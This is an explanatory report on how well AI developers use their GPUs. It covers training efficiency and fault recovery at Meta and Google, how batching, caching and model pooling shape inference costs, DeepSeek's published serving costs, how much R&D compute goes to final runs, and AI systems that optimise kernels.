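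With 2,048 GPUs and the same batch, the arithmetic takes 1.4 seconds and the exchange still takes 0.7, so the share of time lost rises to about a third. The pipeline also idles more, because twice as many replicas share the batch and each gets half as many micro-batches. In the eight-stage example, going from 32 micro-batches to 16 raises the idle share from 18% to 30%. Engineers can enlarge the batch to compensate, but beyond some size the model learns less per token.

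Network traffic also has further to travel. According to the handbook, placing a job on randomly chosen nodes in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion.

Rare faults also become routine in large clusters. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Some faults slow a job without stopping it. Congestion that does this lasts 72 minutes on average, or more than 200 of Meta's 20-second steps.

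Small trials may not reveal such problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a model called Solar Open on 504 Nvidia B200s in 63 nodes. A storage bottleneck appeared only at about 60 nodes, after tests on two to four had shown nothing wrong. Faults were also concentrated in a few nodes. Three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times operators had to exclude a node from a job.

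### Making each step faster

The most direct remedy for slow communication is to overlap it with arithmetic. The backward pass starts with the model's last layer, so GPUs can exchange that layer's gradients while they calculate those of earlier layers. In the example with 1,024 GPUs, overlapping the whole exchange would make training 1.25 times as fast. Google engineers split both the communication and the calculations that depend on it into smaller pieces, so that more of the work could overlap. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made training up to 1.38 times as fast, and that a model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% of peak on 1,024 TPUs.

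Fused kernels reduce traffic between memory and processor. If three small operations in a row each read a table from memory and write it back, the data moves six times. A single kernel that does all three reads the table once and writes it once. Compilers, the programs that translate a researcher's code into instructions for the chip, can do much of this fusion automatically. Wongpanich and colleagues credit Google's XLA compiler with a sevenfold gain on a benchmark based on BERT, an older language model, though that gain comes from the whole compiler, not fusion alone.

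Lower-precision arithmetic can speed up the multiplications themselves. 8-bit numbers double the peak speed, but training speeds up by less because the rest of each step takes as long as before. If matrix multiplication takes 60% of a step, halving that part makes the step 1.43 times as fast. A run with an MFU of 40% would then have an MFU of only 29% measured against the 8-bit peak, even though it would finish much sooner. Engineers also have to check that the rounding errors don't harm the model.

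### Failures and the checkpoint interval

To limit the work lost in a crash, a training job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else the job needs to resume. How often it should save one depends on how often it fails.

The best-known example is Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 16,000 H100s. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours and roughly one per 50,000 GPU-hours. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without an error message.

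If GPUs fail independently at that rate, a cluster's average time between failures is 50,000 hours divided by the number of GPUs. Let M be that time, C the time the job pauses to save a checkpoint and T the interval between checkpoints. The job spends a share C/T of its time saving. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another T/2M. The total is smallest when

T = √(2CM).

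With pauses of one minute, this gives:

| GPUs | Average time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 77 minutes | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 24 minutes | 8% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |

The formula is only approximate when failures are as frequent as in the last row. It also leaves out restart time. If each restart takes ten minutes, the cluster of 1,000 GPUs loses another 0.3% of its time and the cluster of 100,000 loses another third of its time.

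Meta's failure rate was even higher than this simple scaling predicts. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 95–97% of the time went to effective training. At that interruption rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted once every 50 minutes, but Meta's figure for that scale is once every 18 minutes.

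Restarts also took longer. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a complete restart took up to ten minutes. A job that fails every 18 minutes could therefore have as few as 8 productive minutes between failures, or 44% of its time. This figure excludes repeated work. Meta normally writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so the job would usually crash before reaching the next one.

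### Recovering without stopping everything

Saving checkpoints faster reduces lost compute at any scale. In asynchronous checkpointing, the GPUs pass a copy of the model's state to other hardware, which writes it to storage while the GPUs resume training. If this cuts the pause from a minute to five seconds, the loss in the last row of the table falls from 26% to about 7%.

When training its first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the model's state in memory and restored the job from one of them after a hardware failure, according to *Gemini* (2023).

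Meta developed a method for training on 100,000 GPUs that avoids restarting the whole cluster when one fails. It divided its 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 continue. The returning replica copies the current weights from a healthy replica while the others train, and contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so all 12 finish the step with identical weights.

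Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. In their estimate, out of every 18 minutes, the cluster stops for 3, runs on 11 of its 12 replicas for 7 and runs at full strength for 8. In the single full-scale test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, which gives about 72% by the same calculation. Two software problems caused part of the three-minute stop, and Meta had not yet repeated the test with both fixed. In smaller tests, on 256 GPUs, dropping replicas made no clear difference to the quality of the finished model.

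Google's training system for Gemini 2.5 also continues with fewer chips after a failure. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, reports that each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and that training ran at about 97% of normal speed during repairs. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or were discarded later when engineers debugged the model, so only about 89% of the run was spent on steps that were kept.

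### Storage and scheduling

Slow storage can delay both data loading and restarts. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Prativadi and colleagues (2026) tested storage systems at Meta by running researchers' everyday tasks on them. After one supplier's software update, loading a checkpoint took up to eight times as long on large jobs. When many machines opened the same file at once, each could wait about five seconds. The supplier fixed the bug after Meta reported it.

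One storage system was slow to read 800,000 small files in a single folder. Spreading them over many folders made reading them nearly three times as fast and required no new software. The system that was 80 times faster at listing files was slower at copying code, so no single system was best for everything. These speedups apply to storage operations, and a whole training run speeds up by less unless the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for files.

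Better scheduling reduces the time that chips spend waiting for a suitable job. On Google's older TPU systems, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent chips were free. Since 2021 Google has connected racks of 64 chips with optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between cables. As Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, the scheduler can now combine any two free racks for such a job. The switches also let operators replace a broken rack with a spare one without moving cables.

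Google's scheduler also avoids interrupting the largest jobs, which take longest to restart, and tends to move medium-sized ones instead. Wongpanich and colleagues found that a job of any size has all the chips it needs available together more than 95% of the time.

### The best figures for whole runs

*MegaScale* (2024) reports the highest MFU among these large runs. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, 1.34 times the MFU of the Megatron-LM software on the same task. *EngGPT2* (2026), on an open language model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give much lower figures.

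| Run | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | 3,072 GPUs | 52% |
| Google's PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPUs | 46% |
| *MegaScale*, 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | Up to about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 2026 | 98,000 H100s | About 45% |
| *EngGPT2*, 2026 | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Nvidia B300s | 21%, or 18% with warm-up after restarts |

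The 45% is Meta's 450 trillion FLOP/s per GPU divided by the H100's 16-bit peak. The 52% may include recomputation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40–70% for leading models, but none of these runs comes close to 70%. Google reached 72%, but on only 1,024 chips.

A B300's 16-bit peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so at 21% utilisation it reaches about 470 trillion, slightly more than each of Meta's H100s did at 45%. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that engineers have become worse at training models. High utilisation is harder to reach when memory and networks have to keep up with a much faster processor and when the model, like Beam, uses only some of its parameters for each token.

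Most of these figures describe pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems, usually has lower utilisation. The EngGPT2 team attributes this to small batches, frequent synchronisation and waiting while the model generates answers.

The best goodput figures are higher, but they count only losses from interruptions. Google reported 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a figure of over 97% for the company's next training chip, TPU 8t, but this is a design target, not a measurement.

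Wongpanich and colleagues introduced ML Productivity Goodput, a metric that multiplies scheduling, runtime and program efficiency. Google uses it to find where its fleet loses the most compute, but has not published the overall result.

The factors can mislead when considered separately. Runtime efficiency, for example, is the share of time a job spends making progress. A job that calculates for 90 hours and spends 10 starting up and saving has a runtime efficiency of 90%. If a better compiler cuts the calculation to 60 hours, the job finishes 30 hours sooner, but its runtime efficiency falls to 86%.

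### AI systems that tune the hardware

AI systems now do some of this engineering. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. This method suits the work well because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

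Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would be 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel up to 32.5% faster and an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini 23% faster. The matrix-multiplication speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so that kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of it. A large speedup to one kernel can therefore save only a small share of a whole run's time, though 1% of a very large run is still a lot of chip time.

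Other companies have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes AI-written kernels in production at Meta that ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the earlier versions. *CAKE* (2026) reports an average gain of 14% for one kernel on Nvidia's B200, measured against the system's own first working version rather than an expert's.

One test in *KernelShift* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with an expert kernel. The model had to speed up a matrix multiplication on an Apple M4 chip, starting from a program that ran at 0.4% of the speed of the expert's version. Its first attempt did not compile and the next two gave wrong results, but after 29 tool calls it had reached 94% of the expert's speed. Getting this close on an unfamiliar chip is useful to a team with no specialist for it.

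By May 2026, AlphaEvolve was also helping to design Google's next TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That far exceeds Google's own 1% gain, perhaps because its engineers had already optimised Gemini heavily.

### What other developers can copy

Many of the remedies are available to anyone. Free software such as PyTorch and JAX supports lower precision, compilation and asynchronous checkpointing. A small team can also use more micro-batches, run its jobs on neighbouring nodes or reorganise its files without buying anything.

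Meta's recovery method takes far more work. Its engineers wrote new communication software and built a simulator to test the system before the GPUs arrived. The simulator exposed a nine-second delay in coordinating the replicas, which the engineers cut to 0.7 seconds. They could run only one short test at full scale. Google's optical switches are part of its TPU systems, so other developers can benefit from them only by renting TPUs.

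Smaller developers rarely need those remedies, because at Llama 3's failure rate a cluster of 64 GPUs would have only about one interruption a month. Small teams lose more compute to slow programs, which they may not have the skill to fix. EngGPT2's main training phase lasted about 23 days at an average MFU of 21%. It would have taken less than 16 days if MFU had stayed throughout at the 31% reached in its best stretches.

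AI tools could supply some of that skill. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026). But people still have to set up the work. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest in which the coding agents Codex and Claude Code wrote GPU kernels and interpreted the speed measurements. People built the testing system, collected the reference material and switched between models when progress stalled.

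## How better-used GPUs make AI cheaper to run

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference every time someone uses it. If the same GPUs can answer more requests in an hour, each answer costs less to produce. It is harder to say how much of the fall in AI prices comes from better-used GPUs, because models, chips and competition have changed at the same time.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

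Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. The GPU stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in its memory, in what is called the key-value (KV) cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

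When an H100 processes a 4,000-token prompt for a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, it performs about 4,000 operations for each byte of weights it reads. That is far more than the roughly 295 needed to keep its Tensor Cores busy. The arithmetic takes at least 65 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 5, so arithmetic limits the speed.

When the GPU decodes for a single user, it reads the same 16 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. Reading them still takes 5 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds.

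### Batching and the cost of a token

The remedy is to decode for many users at once, so that the GPU reads the weights once to produce a token for everyone in the batch. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calculates that, for a model's output layer, the cost per token is inversely proportional to the number of users until arithmetic becomes the limit, then stays flat. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, that point comes at about 295 users.

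In practice, the KV cache reduces the saving, because each user has a separate cache and the GPU has to read all of them at every step. In a common design for a model of this size, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or about half a gigabyte for a 4,000-token text.

To turn speed into money, divide what the GPU costs by what it produces:

cost per token = hourly GPU price / tokens produced per hour.

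A GPU that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $0.83 per million. At 3,000 tokens a second, the cost falls to $0.28 per million. If the GPU is busy only half the time, both costs double, because the operator pays for the idle hours too.

An H100 running the 8-billion-weight model with 4,000 tokens of text per user could decode at most at the following speeds if memory bandwidth were the only limit.

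| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | MFU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 203 | 0.3% | $4.11 |
| 16 | 137 | 2,200 | 4% | $0.38 |
| 64 | 68 | 4,330 | 7% | $0.19 |
| 120 | 42 | 5,100 | 8% | $0.16 |

Going from one user to 64 cuts the cost by a factor of 21, but each user's text appears at a third of the speed. Going from 64 to 120 cuts the cost by only another 15% and fills nearly all of the GPU's memory. MFU never rises above about 8%, although memory bandwidth is fully used in every row.

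Measurements on real systems show the same trade-off. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* quotes two runs from a public benchmark, both with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. A system of Nvidia B300s serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to one user produced 216 tokens a second, with the first token after 0.35 seconds. A system of B200s handling 64 requests at once produced 40 tokens a second for each, with the first token after 4.25 seconds. The second system's total output was about 12 times as high, but the chips differed, so batching doesn't explain the whole difference.

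A model's cost per token therefore depends on how fast the provider runs it. In *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Erdil calculates the fastest speed a provider can offer at each cost, allowing for network delays as well as arithmetic and memory. Providers have to choose a speed based on how long they think their customers are willing to wait.

### Keeping the batch full

Batching saves money only while the batch is full. Suppose a GPU starts four requests together, and their answers need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. If it waits for the longest answer to finish before taking new requests, it runs 1,000 steps and produces 1,600 of a possible 4,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues' AI agents lost GPU time to this kind of waiting when they trained their model.

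Continuous batching removes the wait by replacing finished answers in the batch with waiting requests after every step. In this example, it could raise output by up to 2.5 times. It doesn't help when all answers have the same length or when no requests are waiting.

Memory limits how many requests fit in a batch. The simplest way to allocate it is to reserve enough KV cache for each request to hold the longest text the service allows. If that is 16,000 tokens, each request to the 8-billion-weight model reserves 2.1 gigabytes, and 30 requests fit beside the weights on an H100. If the average text is 4,000 tokens, three quarters of the reserved space stays empty.

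Paged memory works like the memory of an ordinary computer. The software divides the cache into small blocks and gives a request another block only when the request has filled its last one. The blocks don't have to be next to each other, so little space is lost between requests. About 120 requests now fit, and by the same arithmetic as in the table, total output rises by about 60%. Output rises less than the fourfold increase in requests because the GPU has more cache to read at each step.

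A service can also keep a cache after finishing an answer. If the next prompt begins with the same text, such as the conversation so far, the GPU can skip prefill for that text. This matters a great deal for AI agents, which send the same growing text back to the model at every step. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of production services. In the coding sessions behind their benchmark, the cache hit rate is above 95%, so the GPUs process fewer than one prompt token in 20.

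### Separate machines and drafted tokens

Prefill and decoding interfere with each other when they share a GPU. In the example with 64 users, a decoding step takes about 15 milliseconds. If a new 4,000-token prompt arrives, its prefill takes at least 65 milliseconds, and everyone else's text pauses for at least the time it takes to generate four tokens.

Many services therefore use separate machines for the two phases. One group of GPUs reads the prompt and builds its KV cache, then sends the cache over the network to another group, which writes the answer. Sending a half-gigabyte cache at 50 gigabytes a second takes about 10 milliseconds. The operator can then tune each group for its own limit. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean describe the aim as making heavy use of arithmetic capacity during prefill and memory bandwidth during decoding. But if the operator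 puts too many GPUs in one group and too few in the other, some machines sit idle while requests wait for the others.

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say four. The large model then processes all four in a single pass, which takes barely longer than producing one token because the GPU reads the large model's weights only once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. With the right rule for rejecting drafts, the answers are statistically the same as those the large model would have written alone.

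If the large model accepts each draft with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass produces an average of 3.4 tokens. If drafting adds a fifth to the time of each pass, decoding is 2.8 times as fast as without drafting. At an acceptance rate of 50%, it is 1.6 times as fast. The gain shrinks once batches are large enough for arithmetic to limit speed, because rejected tokens then use capacity that could have served other users.

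### Pooling many models on shared GPUs

All these methods depend on enough people wanting the same model, but cloud companies also host models that hardly anyone uses. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of 779 models at Alibaba Cloud received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

The obvious solution is to put several models on one GPU, but an 80-gigabyte chip holds at most two models with 14 billion weights each. Another is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it after the answer. This works less well than one might expect, because answers take so long. If requests for each of M models arrive at random at a rate λ and take a time T to answer, the average number of models in use is

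M × (1 − e^(−λT)).

If a service hosts 100 models, and each gets one request every 27 seconds on average and takes 17 seconds to answer, about 47 models are in use at any moment. The service therefore needs about 47 GPUs, or roughly one for every two models, even though each model gets few requests.

Aegaeon, a system that Xiang and colleagues built, can switch models in the middle of an answer. A GPU decodes briefly for one model, moves that model's KV cache out of its memory, then loads another model and continues with that one. Users rarely notice, because the GPU produces tokens faster than it has to deliver them, and the surplus covers the pauses. Without optimisation, each switch could take tens of seconds. The engineers cut the delay by up to 97%, partly by loading the next model while the current one is still running. About half of the switches are now almost instant, and the rest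 take less than a second.

Tests of Aegaeon used 16 H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The models had mostly 6 to 14 billion weights, and the targets were a first token within 10 seconds and each later token within a tenth of a second. Ten decoding GPUs served up to 70 models. Aegaeon handled 2 to 2.5 times as many requests as ServerlessLLM, a system that switches models only between answers. Aegaeon already included continuous batching and paged memory, so pooling can add to the gains from those techniques.

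But this depends on users accepting slower responses. When both targets were cut to a fifth of their normal length, to 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer beat MuxServe, which keeps two models on each GPU.

In production, Alibaba used Aegaeon to serve 47 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, which cut the number of Nvidia H20 GPUs they needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilisation over 70 hours was 48%, compared with 13% to 34% across the earlier installations. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed targets in that time. Utilisation rose by a smaller factor than the number of GPUs fell, perhaps because requests for a model pile up between its turns on a GPU, which can then process them as a batch.

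This is strong evidence for rarely used models, but it comes from Alibaba's measurements of its own system and is of little use for judging popular models. If the company saved 82% of the GPUs behind all its rarely used models, it would free about 4,500 of the 30,000. That would lower the average cost of a request across the whole service by only about 15%.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

AI companies seldom publish what it costs them to serve a popular model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its costs for two large models, V3 and R1, over a 24-hour period on 27 and 28 February 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from a cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. They used an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $87,072.

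DeepSeek's GPUs each produced an average of about 1,070 output tokens a second. By the formula above, assigning the whole cost to output tokens gives $0.52 per million. DeepSeek also reported that a node processes 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill, including those from the cache, or produces 14,800 output tokens a second in decoding. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decoding, a total that almost exactly matches the reported average. Splitting the cost this way gives about $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

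DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models use about 37 billion of their weights for each token. On that basis, the decoding nodes ran at about 14% of their peak 16-bit computing speed, not counting the computation for attention. This model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was close to the 11% reported for xAI's training, even though the service was unusually well organised.

DeepSeek kept its costs low partly by generating answers slowly. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account, gives an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each answer. At that speed, each decoding node was generating about 700 answers at once.

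A profit margin of 545%, which DeepSeek called theoretical, attracted the most attention. If customers had paid R1's price for every token, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 that day, or 6.5 times the rent. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that actual revenue was "substantially lower" because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services. DeepSeek needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent, but it did not publish its actual revenue.

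The calculation also leaves out training, research and staff. It counts only the nodes in use for inference, and that number varied with demand. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports a peak of 278 nodes. DeepSeek moved spare nodes to research and training at night, so it was reasonable not to count them. A company with no other work for them would have paid for all 278 around the clock, raising the day's cost by 23%. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, which can change without any change in engineering.

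The throughput figures are consistent with each other, so they are good evidence that a busy service can produce tokens cheaply. They don't establish that DeepSeek made a profit. They also cover only one day, chosen by the company, so they can't show how its costs changed over time.

### Cost, price and finished tasks

The cost per token is what a provider spends, and the price per token is what it charges. Customers care most about the cost of a finished task. Suppose one model is priced at $10 per million tokens and needs 2,000 tokens for a task, while another is priced at $2 but reasons at length and needs 20,000. The task costs 2 cents with the first model and 4 cents with the second, although the second model's tokens are five times cheaper. If the second model also fails half the time, each finished task costs an average of 8 cents, plus the time someone spends finding the failures.

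The best-known estimate of falling AI prices comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the price falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This comes close to measuring the price of completing a task, because it counts the tokens a model uses as well as the price of each.

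One example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, achieving it cost about 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. That fall is much faster than 13-fold a year, but it fits a pattern in the data, where the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years.

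A job involves more than answering a benchmark question. A reader of the article, writing as Mira, pointed out that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly. People still have to do much of this checking. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capability index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

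Other ways of measuring give much smaller price falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each score, so both results can be right. Zhu's data don't establish any fall in the cost of completing a task. But the data rely on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover few of the cheapest models, so Zhu concludes that they cannot test Epoch's result.

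Costs have risen, however, for customers who always want the best model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### How much of the price fall comes from utilisation

Roodman and Bye don't break down their 13-fold fall by cause. Gundlach and colleagues did so for the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall they found over an earlier period, April 2024 to November 2025.

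They compared how fast prices fell across all models with how fast they fell for open-weight models alone. Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the GPUs. A faster fall among all models therefore suggests that closed-model companies were cutting their margins. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, and called the remainder algorithmic progress. Multiplying the three factors (lower margins, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress) gives the total fall in price.

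| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lower margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Everything else | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Everything else" includes better serving, the shift to mixture-of-experts models, and smaller models that match older, larger ones because they learned from better data or from a larger model's answers. Nobody has measured these separately. As an illustration, if better serving raised output per GPU 1.5-fold a year, the models themselves would account for a little over 2-fold.

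The estimate is also quite uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval around 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the figure but calls it far from ideal, because it comes from two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period.

Better chips may explain some of the remainder. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the price of arithmetic, but decoding depends more on memory. If chips have become better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, as Li's estimates of capacity imply, the figure in the hardware row is too low and software explains less of the total.

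Companies may also be selling at a loss. Nils Lehr, another reader of Epoch's article, objected that investors have been subsidising prices, so prices may have fallen further than costs. Roodman and Bye themselves suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology push the price down. That would help explain why prices fall fastest at the start.

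List prices are a rough check on whether providers pass the savings from better serving on to customers. If they did so directly, the price of an existing model should fall as engineers learn to run it more cheaply. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the improvement came with new models. Providers may have kept the savings, or used them to offer faster answers or lower the prices of new models. Zhu's list prices also exclude discounts for cached text and large customers.

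Utilisation also has a ceiling. A company whose GPUs go from 5% busy to fully busy cuts its costs 20-fold, but it can do this only once, and at Epoch's rate prices fall that much in about 14 months. In the H100 example, batching cuts costs another 25-fold before the memory is full. Together these gains cut costs 500-fold for a service that started with one user per GPU and machines idle 95% of the time, and few commercial services can have started from such a low base. At Epoch's rate, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years, so even in this very generous case better models, better chips and lower margins must account for part of the fall.

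The second premise, that better-used GPUs make AI cheaper to run, therefore holds for the cost of producing a token, as long as demand fills the recovered capacity and users accept the speed. The saving can be very large when a service uses its GPUs badly, as it was for Alibaba's rarely used models. The premise is much weaker for the price customers pay. Better-used GPUs have probably contributed to the fall in prices, but no one has measured their share, and they could not have sustained the fall on their own.

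## How GPU time becomes research results

Several AI developers whose finances are partly known spend more on compute for research and development (R&D) than on compute for serving customers. The third premise, that more usable compute makes research faster, depends on how researchers use their GPU-hours and how long they wait for them.

### What research compute buys

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D. Only about a tenth of that R&D spending paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, basic research, generating training data and training models that were never released.

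Epoch AI's estimate starts from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, R&D compute would total $6 billion, and final runs would make up 8% of it. The documents also relied on projections for the last months of the year.

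Epoch AI estimated the cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5, by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. With 60,000 GPUs running for 120 days at $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $350 million, most of the roughly $480 million for all final runs.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, whose listing documents give their total R&D spending on compute, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out the cost of the final runs from the FLOP that each model needed:

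cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

At a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 25%, training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million H800 GPU-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. By this method, final training runs accounted for 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share to 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments used to develop them.

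These figures are all shares of spending. Experiments usually have a lower MFU than final runs, because GPUs wait between trials and jobs fail. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the MFU of its other research, the 10% of spending that went to those runs would have bought about 18% of the FLOP.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Core Memory's interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploration uses more compute than training the finished model, which also fits the broad pattern.

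Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's R&D shares are hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company sells access to its models, but OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's 2024 accounts therefore leave out some of the compute that served its models, which makes R&D look like a larger share of the total.

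### From an idea to a decision

To test a new design, a researcher usually starts by training small models with and without it and comparing their losses, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If the new design does better, the team tries it in a larger run, because some improvements shrink or disappear as models grow. The team then decides whether to use the design in a final run, test it further or drop it.

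GPU runs take up only part of a research cycle. Suppose the code takes two days to write, a small run takes one day, a larger run takes four, and studying the results takes three. The cycle lasts ten days. If the larger run also waits four days for GPUs, the cycle lasts 14. Making both runs twice as fast would save two and a half days, while removing the queue would save four.

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) traced such delays at Microsoft by following 96,260 jobs over 75 days in late 2017, on thousands of GPUs shared by 14 groups. Each group had a quota, and the scheduler lent any unused GPUs to groups that wanted more. It could interrupt jobs to take GPUs back, but only once 90% of all GPUs were in use.

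Fragmentation, in which enough GPUs are free but spread across different machines, caused more waiting than quotas did. When two thirds of the GPUs were in use, fewer than one server in 20 was completely empty. Fragmentation accounted for about 80% of the waiting time, and for 98% of the delays to jobs that needed more than eight GPUs.

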